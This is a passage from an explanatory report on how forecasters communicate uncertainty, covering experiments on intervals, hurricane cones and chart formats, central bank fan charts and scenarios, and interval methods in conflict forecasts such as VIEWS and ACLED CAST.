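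Each student saw intervals of only one size, so none could compare a wide version with a narrow one. The students also knew each interval's probability level and had studied forecasting. The preference for narrow intervals may depend on seeing rival forecasts side by side without a stated probability, which is how the public often sees them.

### Hurricane cones and simulated tracks

The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone around the forecast path of a storm's centre. The cone widens as the forecast extends further ahead, but it does not show the storm's size or strength.

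*Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, a conference abstract, describes an experiment that compared five ways of drawing a storm forecast: three versions of the cone, a single path without uncertainty, and a set of many possible paths. Joslyn and Savelli report the main finding, which Ruginski and colleagues published in 2016. People who saw uncertainty displays thought the storm would do more damage as time went on, while those who saw the single path did not. This is a deterministic construal error, and it comes from the cone's growing width, the same feature that makes the cone correct.

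In later experiments, people judged the likely damage to oil rigs at different positions. According to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, they were less likely to think the storm was growing in size and intensity when they saw separate paths than when they saw a cone. But with separate paths, they expected more damage to a rig on one of the lines than to a rig between lines. The Psychonomic Society's *Preparing for Nate and Ophelia* adds that people usually expected more damage at the rig nearer the centre of the forecast, but less consistently when the farther rig was on a line. The lines are only a sample of possible paths, so a town between two of them may be in as much danger as a town on one.

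These results may not carry over fully to fan charts of sales or inflation forecasts. A wide shape on a map looks like a large object, whereas the labelled scale on a fan chart gives the band's width in the units of the forecast. Readers can still mistake the ends of the band for an expected high and low.

### Charts compared with text

Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, compared several displays in a task that few participants had seen before. A vegetable company had to choose a ship to cross an icy strait in three days' time. A small ship cost £1,000 but could break only 1 metre of ice, and thicker ice would spoil £8,000 of vegetables. A large ship cost £5,000 and could break 5 metres.

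The 138 participants included 79 academics and forecasters, whom Mulder and colleagues classed as experts. Everyone saw forecasts with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of ice thicker than 1 metre, in four formats:

- text giving only that probability
- a many-line plot of ten simulated forecasts
- a fan chart of the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% quantiles
- box plots of the same quantiles.

The format made no significant difference to which ship people chose. On average, experts made 1.81 economically rational choices out of three and non-experts made 1.67, when guessing would give 1.5. The paper gives 56% as the probability at which the large ship becomes worthwhile, but the stated costs imply 50%, because the large ship costs £4,000 more and avoids a loss of £8,000. Both choices therefore had the same expected cost at the 50% forecast, so only two of the three forecasts tested whether people could use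 the information.

The format affected how uncertain people thought the ice thickness was. The average gap between the highest and lowest thickness they expected was 1.91 metres with the many-line plot, 1.76 with the box plots, 1.66 with the fan and 1.55 with text. Some of this variation is sensible, since the many-line plot showed the most extreme simulations while the fan and box plots stopped at the 10% and 90% quantiles. But the fan and box plots showed the same quantiles, so the difference between those two comes from how they were drawn.

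*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* compared a line plot of 20 individual forecasts of children's growth with six displays of their mean and standard deviation. The line plot led to the least biased judgements, while summary bands led people to overestimate probabilities.

A quantile dot plot also breaks the forecast into separate outcomes, but each one has a known share of the probability. For the delivery delay, a plot with 20 dots would place them at the 2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5%, ..., 97.5% quantiles, so each dot stands for a 5% chance. Three dots would lie beyond 20 days, at 20.8, 25.9 and 36.9 days. A manager could count them, estimate the risk at 15% (the exact figure is 13.5%) and decide to rent the machine. The crowd of dots at short delays would also show the lopsided shape. But with only 20 dots, the manager could not tell a 13% risk from a 15% one.

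In one experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review, people had to combine readings from sensors that disagreed. Those who saw dot plots or density curves gave more weight to the reliable sensors than those who saw confidence intervals, and those who saw only single values tended to take a plain average. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Uncertainty Visualization*, also favour displays that show more of the distribution. They note that both experts and novices find intervals hard to use, and that errors persist after extensive instruction. One reason is that people treat a drawn boundary as a line between two categories, such as danger inside a contour and safety just outside it.

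### Adding a statement of expert confidence

Forecasters sometimes have doubts that their model doesn't capture, for example because it omits an important factor. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) tested the effect of adding the experts' confidence in the forecast to a chart. Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. They saw a wind-speed forecast with a 50% interval and decided whether to shut off the power in case the wind exceeded 50 mph.

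A correct decision earned 5 cents, every shut-off cost 2 cents, and leaving the power on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. With these payments, shutting off the power is worthwhile if the probability of dangerous wind is above 35%.

In the first experiment, 296 people saw forecasts with a statement of high confidence, a statement of low confidence or no statement. Low confidence led to more shut-offs when the probability was 25%, but fewer when it was 50% or 75%. High confidence had little effect except at 95%. Someone who trusts a forecast less might sensibly move its probability towards an average, which could explain both changes. But the outcomes that determined payments followed the chart's probabilities, so both changes lowered participants' expected earnings. Fygenson and colleagues leave open how much low confidence should change the decision.

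Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, compared text with symbols below the chart and with changes to the band itself, using blur, transparency or colour. Most versions had much the same effect as text. With transparent symbols or a dark "fog" around the band, the difference in effect between high and low confidence was larger at low probabilities and smaller at high probabilities. People associated red, yellow and green with danger as well as uncertainty. The effects of "medium" confidence did not differ consistently from those of "high".

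Fygenson and colleagues also cite earlier work with a similar task in which people acted more cautiously when they saw a 95% interval than a 50% one. They suggest that people may simply check whether the interval crosses the danger line. For someone who follows this rule, the forecaster's choice of level sets the risk at which they act: with equal-tailed intervals, 25% for a 50% interval, 10% for an 80% interval and 2.5% for a 95% interval.

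### Choosing the wording and the display

The evidence most clearly supports stating the nominal level in words and numbers next to the interval. Without it, people disagree about whether width means certainty, and they cannot work out the probability outside a band in a chart. Savelli and Joslyn also found that people misread their chart far more often than the same interval in text, which is another reason not to rely on a drawing alone.

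Moderate evidence supports using levels of about 60% to 80% to give a general idea of the forecast. The main direct evidence is Rinne and Mazzocco's experiment, which used students, symmetric forecasts and quick estimates. A 95% interval is still appropriate for someone who must plan for rare outcomes. Løhre and colleagues suggest giving a narrow and a wide interval together, as Roulston and Kaplan did successfully with temperatures, but none of these studies isolated the effect of the second interval.

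For a lopsided forecast, the forecaster should give the interval, its tail probabilities and the median. The median can be stated as "There is an even chance that the delay will be less than 7 days." This advice is based on people's tendency to assume that a forecast has a normal distribution, but no experiment has tested the advice directly.

No chart type is best for every task. If users have different thresholds, a quantile dot plot lets each of them count the outcomes past their own threshold, and the experiments on bus arrivals and sensors provide reasonable support for using it. Many-line plots suit users who need a sense of the possible paths, but not those who will look up one place on a map.

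A statement of low confidence changes decisions, but no evidence shows that it improves them. Forecasters who can quantify their doubts should widen the interval instead, because the user can then weigh the new probability against the costs. If they can't, a short sentence giving the reason for the doubt is a sensible choice, since no visual alternative was clearly better than text.

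## How forecasting institutions report uncertainty

Central banks have published forecast intervals for decades, but several now give more prominence to scenarios without probabilities. Conflict forecasters have long published single estimates, but some are moving towards intervals and full distributions.

### The fan chart

A fan chart shows intervals at several nominal levels for each future date, with shading that fades towards the edges. The Bank of England introduced one for inflation in 1996 and later added charts for output growth and unemployment. According to Adrian and colleagues, it was the first central bank to communicate economic risks through predictive distributions, and many others copied the format.

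For each future quarter, the Bank described its forecast with three numbers:

1. The mode, or most likely rate of inflation, served as the central projection.
2. The spread started from the size of past forecast errors. Policymakers increased or reduced it if they thought the future was more or less uncertain than the past.
3. The skew expressed their judgement about whether inflation was more likely to end up above or below the mode.

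The resulting distribution consisted of halves of two normal curves with different standard deviations, joined at the mode. The darkest band held 10% of the probability, and each further pair of bands added another 10%, up to 90%. The outer edges of each pair had equal density, so the bands were highest density intervals.

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points below the mode and 1 point above it. The table compares the original kind of band with an equal-tailed one.

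| | Highest density band | Equal-tailed band |
|---|---|---|
| Central 10% | 1.9% to 2.1% | 2.2% to 2.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% to 3.6% | 1.3% to 3.8% |
| Probability below the 90% band | 3.3% | 5% |
| Probability above the 90% band | 6.7% | 5% |

The 90% bands are similar, but the two central bands do not overlap. The highest density band surrounds the mode, while the equal-tailed band surrounds the median of 2.3%. The chance that inflation will exceed 2% is two in three, but someone who took the darkest band for the middle of the forecast would think inflation equally likely to be above or below 2%. The mistake matters if the central bank's target is 2%.

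### The Bernanke review

In 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. Adrian and colleagues report that he found fan charts hard to interpret and communicate, and thought they conveyed little about the reasons for the risks. He recommended giving them less emphasis and relying more on descriptions of risks and on scenarios.

The Bank could address the first criticism with clearer labels or a better chart. The second criticism applies to any chart of this kind, because a distribution for inflation shows how likely 4% inflation is, but not whether energy prices or wages would cause it.

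The Bank began publishing explicit scenarios in November 2025. In April 2026, during an energy shock from the Middle East, it replaced its single central forecast with three scenarios. It still provides fan charts in its public databank, but now bases them only on past forecast errors, so their probabilities no longer include policymakers' judgement about current risks.

### The case for scenarios

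A scenario is a forecast under particular assumptions, such as a long interruption to oil supplies, and sometimes comes from a different model. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which about 45% used scenarios in 2025, up from about a quarter before the pandemic.

One argument for scenarios is that past data can be a poor guide in a crisis. Crises can change the structure of the economy, as Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios*, a European Central Bank (ECB) blog post. In June 2020, ECB staff built three pandemic scenarios before choosing one as the baseline, their main forecast.

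The Bank of Canada makes a similar argument. In April 2025, it published two scenarios instead of a baseline because US trade policy was so uncertain. Cateau, Coletti and Portelance, in *From models to communications*, explain that a single base case can make a forecast seem more precise than it is and tie the Bank's credibility to its forecasting record. They would also prefer the base case to be the most likely outcome rather than the mean. Staff could then describe a lopsided risk in a separate scenario instead of shifting the base case to account for it.

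Central banks can also use scenarios to explain how they would adjust policy to different combinations of inflation, weak demand and financial stress. Adrian (2026) recommends this in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He argues that promises about future interest rates became damaging when inflation surged after the pandemic. The note gives his own views rather than IMF policy.

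Central banks differ on how much to reveal about the possible paths of interest rates. Sweden's Riksbank publishes an interest-rate path for each scenario. In *Setting the scenario* (2026), Bank of Canada deputy governor Toni Gravelle discussed how scenarios help the Bank consider different paths for the economy and inflation. But he also resisted calls to set out the potential path of interest rates more clearly, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada official downplays need for more forward guidance* (2026).

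### The missing probabilities

The ECB (2026) published energy-price scenarios with its March projections and stated that its staff "do not assign any probabilities" to them. The scenarios also assume no monetary or fiscal response beyond what is in the baseline. If the assumed energy shock occurred, policymakers would react, so the economy might follow a different path from the one in the scenario.

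The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) put economic growth in 2027 at 1.2% in the baseline, 1.4% in a milder scenario, 0.9% in an adverse one and 0.4% in a severe one. Suppose a construction firm should postpone a project if the chance of growth below 0.5% is more than 10%. The severe scenario shows how such weak growth could come about, but the firm cannot tell from it whether the chance is 2% or 20%.

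The choice of scenarios can also mislead. Adrian and colleagues note that Federal Reserve staff add and drop scenarios from one meeting to the next, usually without a formal rule. Readers may not know whether a new scenario reflects a change in the economy or in the staff's interests. Cateau and colleagues acknowledge that many of the Bank of Canada's scenarios after the pandemic addressed only how quickly inflation surprises would fade, not whether the model attributed them to the wrong cause.

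The best defence of leaving out probabilities is that nobody can estimate them reliably in an unprecedented situation. Cateau and colleagues suggest that policymakers should then avoid the worst outcomes without doing serious harm in the milder scenarios. This needs no probabilities, but the result depends on which scenarios the staff include. The policy may not protect against the most damaging scenario if the staff leave it out. If they include every conceivable disaster, policymakers still have to decide which ones are too unlikely to be worth guarding against.

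### Weighting scenarios to match a distribution

Adrian and colleagues introduced a compromise called scenario synthesis in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025). The analyst starts with a reference distribution, such as the average of a survey of forecasters, then weights the baseline and the scenarios so that their mixture matches the reference as closely as possible.

Suppose the reference gives a 20% chance that output will shrink next year. The baseline gives a 5% chance, and a credit-crunch scenario gives 80%. If the scenario has weight w and the baseline has the rest, the mixture matches the reference when

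0.05 × (1 − w) + 0.80 × w = 0.20

The solution is a weight of 20%. If the reference gave only a 10% chance of shrinking output, the weight would be about 7%.

With a full distribution of growth rates, an exact match is usually impossible. Adrian and colleagues therefore choose the weights that maximise

π = ∫ f(y) × p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

where f is the density of the mixture and p is the density of the reference. To interpret π, suppose someone sees a growth rate drawn at random from one of the two distributions and guesses which one it came from. If they choose each distribution with a probability proportional to its density at that value, π is the chance that they guess wrong. It is 0.5 when the distributions are identical and close to zero when they hardly overlap.

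They also cap each scenario's weight at the baseline's weight and add a small penalty that keeps the weights away from zero when scenarios are nearly redundant.

They tested the method on Federal Reserve scenarios from December 2007, the month the US recession began. They used two references from the same time, one from New York Fed staff and one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

| | New York Fed reference | Survey reference |
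|---|---|---|
| Chance of negative growth in the reference | 25% | 7% |
| Weight on the baseline (1.3% growth) | 24% | 31% |
| Weight on "credit crunch" (−0.4%) | 24% | 1% |
| Weight on "stronger domestic demand" (1.7%) | 24% | 31% |
| Weight on "more room to grow" (1.9%) | 24% | 31% |
| Combined weight on three other scenarios | 5% | 5% |

The weight on the credit crunch depended almost entirely on the reference. The equal weights in each column suggest that the rule protecting the baseline strongly influenced the results. With the survey reference, "more room to grow" alone matched better (π = 0.469) than the weighted mixture (π = 0.452).

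The weights are therefore generally not the scenarios' probabilities. They would be if all the forecasts and the reference came from one model, and the scenarios covered every possibility without overlapping. In 2007, a scenario with a deeper housing slump had a weight of less than 1%, but this does not mean that such a slump was unlikely. The weight was low because the scenario predicted growth of 0.9%, so close to the baseline that it hardly improved the match.

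Results for December 2018 also depended on the reference. A financial recession had a weight of 7% with one statistical reference and 0.3% with another. Adrian and colleagues recommend reporting the weights for each plausible reference. But their suggested summary for policymakers gives a weight of about 48% "on the Baseline materializing", which many readers would take as a probability.

The method is most useful for checking whether a set of scenarios leaves out important risks. In 2007, even the best mixture gave a severe downturn less probability than the New York Fed's distribution did. This was partly because the staff had published only a single path for each scenario, so Adrian and colleagues had to give every scenario the baseline's spread, with no skew. Someone who needs the chance that growth will fall below a threshold should take it directly from the reference distribution, which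 the mixture only approximates.

Central banks have begun to try the method. A team at the Bank of England applied it to the three scenarios from April 2026. Three years ahead, the mixture captured about 87% of the inflation risk in the Decision Maker Panel survey. The Banque de France has used the method to work out a monetary policy path. *Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026), a post on the ECB's blog, presents it as a way to assess risks.

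### How central bank forecasts affect decisions

The move from fan charts to scenarios is based more on judgement than on measured effects on decisions. Adrian and colleagues quote a review for the Federal Reserve that found "no clear set of best practices" for communicating uncertainty to the public. Cateau and colleagues write that scenarios can work well in public communication if the Bank explains them, and describe its briefings for journalists. They do not compare decisions made with and without scenarios.

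The experiments described earlier give reasons for caution about both fan charts and scenarios. In one, participants planning production did worse with scenarios than with past demand alone. In the other, participants choosing a ship did about equally well with a fan chart and with a sentence giving the probability. Neither experiment involved inflation or people who regularly use central bank forecasts. A central bank could test its own formats by presenting the same forecast to firms as a fan chart, as scenarios or as both, and asking them to make decisions with known costs.

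### The VIEWS challenge

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. The organizers of its 2023/24 challenge asked researchers for full distributions instead of single estimates. Hegre and colleagues describe 24 contributions from 13 teams. The earlier comparison of two forecasts with the same mean comes from this challenge.

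The teams forecast monthly deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. Some forecast deaths for every country, and others for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) explains that the organisers collected the forecasts by the end of June 2024 and stored them securely, so no team could use the outcomes. The teams also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023, for which the outcomes were already known.

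As noted earlier, 87% of the monthly observations for countries were zero. For squares, the share was 99%. The organisers chose three scores, with lower values better in each case:

- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) determines the main ranking.
- A logarithmic score groups deaths into 11 ranges, from zero to more than 1,000. The organisers add one artificial draw to each range, so a forecaster who gave the observed range no probability gets a penalty of 6.9 instead of infinity.
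- The interval score assesses the 90% equal-tailed interval.

Hegre and colleagues calculated average scores for several simple country forecasts over 2018 to 2023:

| Forecast | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero deaths | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| The country's last 12 months, each equally likely | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| Close to the last recorded month | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
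| Random months from any country over 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |

For a forecast of exactly zero, the CRPS equals the number of deaths, so 56.8 is also the average number of deaths per country per month. The interval has no width, so its score is 20 points per death, which gives 1,137.

The forecast from the last 12 months improved the CRPS by only 13% over always predicting zero, but it cut the logarithmic score by more than half. A few very violent months dominate the CRPS. Nine of the ten largest CRPS values for the zero forecast came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. The logarithmic score limits the influence of such months, so it better reflects how a forecast performs in the rest of the world.

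Carrying the last month forward did worst because it treated sudden peaks as permanent. For 2023, this forecast used figures from October 2022 and had a CRPS of 679, compared with 54 for always predicting zero.

### Results from July 2024 onwards

In an interim ranking from February 2025, PRIO placed Conflictology first for both countries and squares. Conflictology is a family of benchmark forecasts that use past death counts directly, like the 12-month forecast above. Two of the teams' statistical models followed closely in the country ranking. The forecast year was not yet over, and Hegre and colleagues warned that one year gives limited evidence because the scores vary so much. They planned to give the earlier test years about equal weight in the final assessment.

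The 12-month benchmark can score well on average because most peaceful countries remain peaceful and many wars continue. But it cannot provide early warning of a war in a previously peaceful country, because it gives zero probability to any deaths in the coming year if the country has had none in the past 12 months.

A more sophisticated model can do better in places with violence. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, first estimate whether any deaths will occur in a square and then how many. Their models beat benchmarks based on past conflict in nearly all comparisons, but only by small margins in the average scores. When they ranked the methods country by country, the benchmarks had an advantage where there was no violence, but the new models were clearly better among countries and years with at least some. An agency choosing a warning system should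 therefore evaluate forecasts separately for places with and without violence, and also look at forecasts for places where violence had not yet begun.

### Single estimates for 2026

In December 2025, PRIO published VIEWS estimates, without intervals, of deaths in state-based conflict in 2026. The estimates included 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. In the press release, PRIO called them best estimates rather than certainties and noted that VIEWS forecasts "tend to err on the conservative side".

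There will be no full-year count for 2026 until the year ends, but readers can compare the estimates with the deaths already recorded when PRIO published them. The monthly rates below assume that all three 2025 counts ran to the end of October.

| | Estimate for 2026 | Recorded in 2025 | Estimated monthly rate as a share of the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 28,300 | 59,600 | 40% |
| Palestine and Israel | 7,700 | 14,000 | 46% |
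| Sudan | 4,300 | 7,200 | 50% |

VIEWS therefore predicted much less violence in all three places. PRIO attributed part of the predicted fall in Palestine and Israel to the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, and explained that the model allowed for a possible end to the wars there and in Ukraine. The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled in a month, but it still implied only half as many deaths per month as in 2025.

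The figures are means, and very different forecasts can have nearly the same mean. At the 2025 rate, the war in Ukraine would cause about 71,500 deaths in a year. A 40% chance that it continued at that rate and a 60% chance of no deaths would give a mean of 28,600, and so would near certainty of about 28,600 deaths. An aid agency would need a much larger reserve in the first case, but the published estimate would be almost the same in both. An interval would show the difference in spread, and separate probabilities for the two outcomes would explain it.

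PRIO also reported that VIEWS had identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. This is evidence that VIEWS can rank countries, but not that its estimates are the right size. Because many wars last for years, a fairer test would check whether its list predicts the ten deadliest countries better than the previous year's list does.

Checking the 2026 estimates also requires using the same definition of conflict deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports 10,029 deaths in Mexico from August 2024 to July 2025. But Mexico was not among the ten countries in PRIO's list, probably because fighting between criminal groups does not count as state-based conflict.

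### Intervals from past errors in CAST

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) predicts the number of violent events, rather than deaths, for provinces, countries and the whole world. It gives a low and a high forecast around each central one. ACLED calls these outer forecasts "scenarios", but unlike a central bank's scenarios, they have an intended coverage and don't describe what would cause them.

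ACLED builds these intervals in five steps:

1. It replays past forecasts for each place and horizon, using a model trained on earlier data.
2. It adjusts the forecasts so that provinces add up to their country and the different types of violence add up to the total.
3. It subtracts each forecast from the number of events that occurred and sorts these errors.
4. It finds a lower and an upper error that enclose the required share of past errors, and adds both to the new forecast.
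5. It smooths the intervals across the six forecast periods.

Suppose CAST forecasts 40 events in a country, and the ten past errors at that horizon are −15, −9, −6, −4, −1, 2, 3, 7, 12 and 26. The range from −9 to 12 contains eight of them, so the 80% interval is 31 to 52 events. The upper end is further from the forecast than the lower end because large errors were more often underestimates.

In the delivery delay example, a range that encloses eight of ten past values has only a 64% chance of containing the next one. The gap between the share enclosed and this chance shrinks with more data. If the errors are exchangeable, a range that encloses 95 of 100 past errors has a 93% chance of containing the next. Standard conformal prediction corrects for the gap by using a slightly wider range, but ACLED describes an adapted method that encloses the required share of past errors without this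 correction.

As an example of the smoothing in the last step, suppose the upper error is 20 events at two periods ahead, 15 at three and 24 at four. ACLED does not specify its smoothing formula, but a simple average of the three would replace the 15 with about 20. The smoothed interval may no longer enclose exactly the intended share of past errors at each horizon, so its coverage needs a separate check on new outcomes.

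ACLED also adjusts intervals that do not contain the central forecast. For example, if both chosen errors are positive, it replaces the lower one with the median of the negative errors. This always widens the interval and makes it look more sensible. But this case arises when nearly all past forecasts were too low, so the central forecast would also be worth correcting.

The method also adds the same past errors whether the new forecast is 40 events or 400. If errors grow with the amount of violence, the interval will be too narrow just after a conflict intensifies. ACLED publishes accuracy measures for previous forecasts every week, but its methodology includes no figures for the coverage of its intervals. Users would need those figures for each horizon, and separately for calm and violent places.

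### How conflict forecasts affect decisions

Hegre and colleagues report that governments and organisations such as the United Nations increasingly use conflict forecasts, sometimes in their own monitoring systems. Germany's foreign ministry funded the VIEWS challenge, and one of its staff sat on the scoring committee. This is evidence that decision-makers want these forecasts, but not that the forecasts improve their decisions.

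PRIO argues that policymakers could act earlier and more efficiently if they knew that a forecast averaging 10 deaths included a small chance of 1,000. The cost-loss rule supports this argument in principle, since cheap preparations can be worthwhile even when the probability is small. But PRIO offers no evidence that officials respond this way. They might ignore a 1% chance, or stop trusting the system after several warnings that weren't followed by war.

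Agencies could test these reporting formats before a crisis. They could give staff the same conflict forecasts as means, intervals or probabilities of passing a threshold, and ask them to divide a fixed budget between countries. The agencies could then compare the expected losses from those choices to see which format helped most, without waiting for rare wars to occur.
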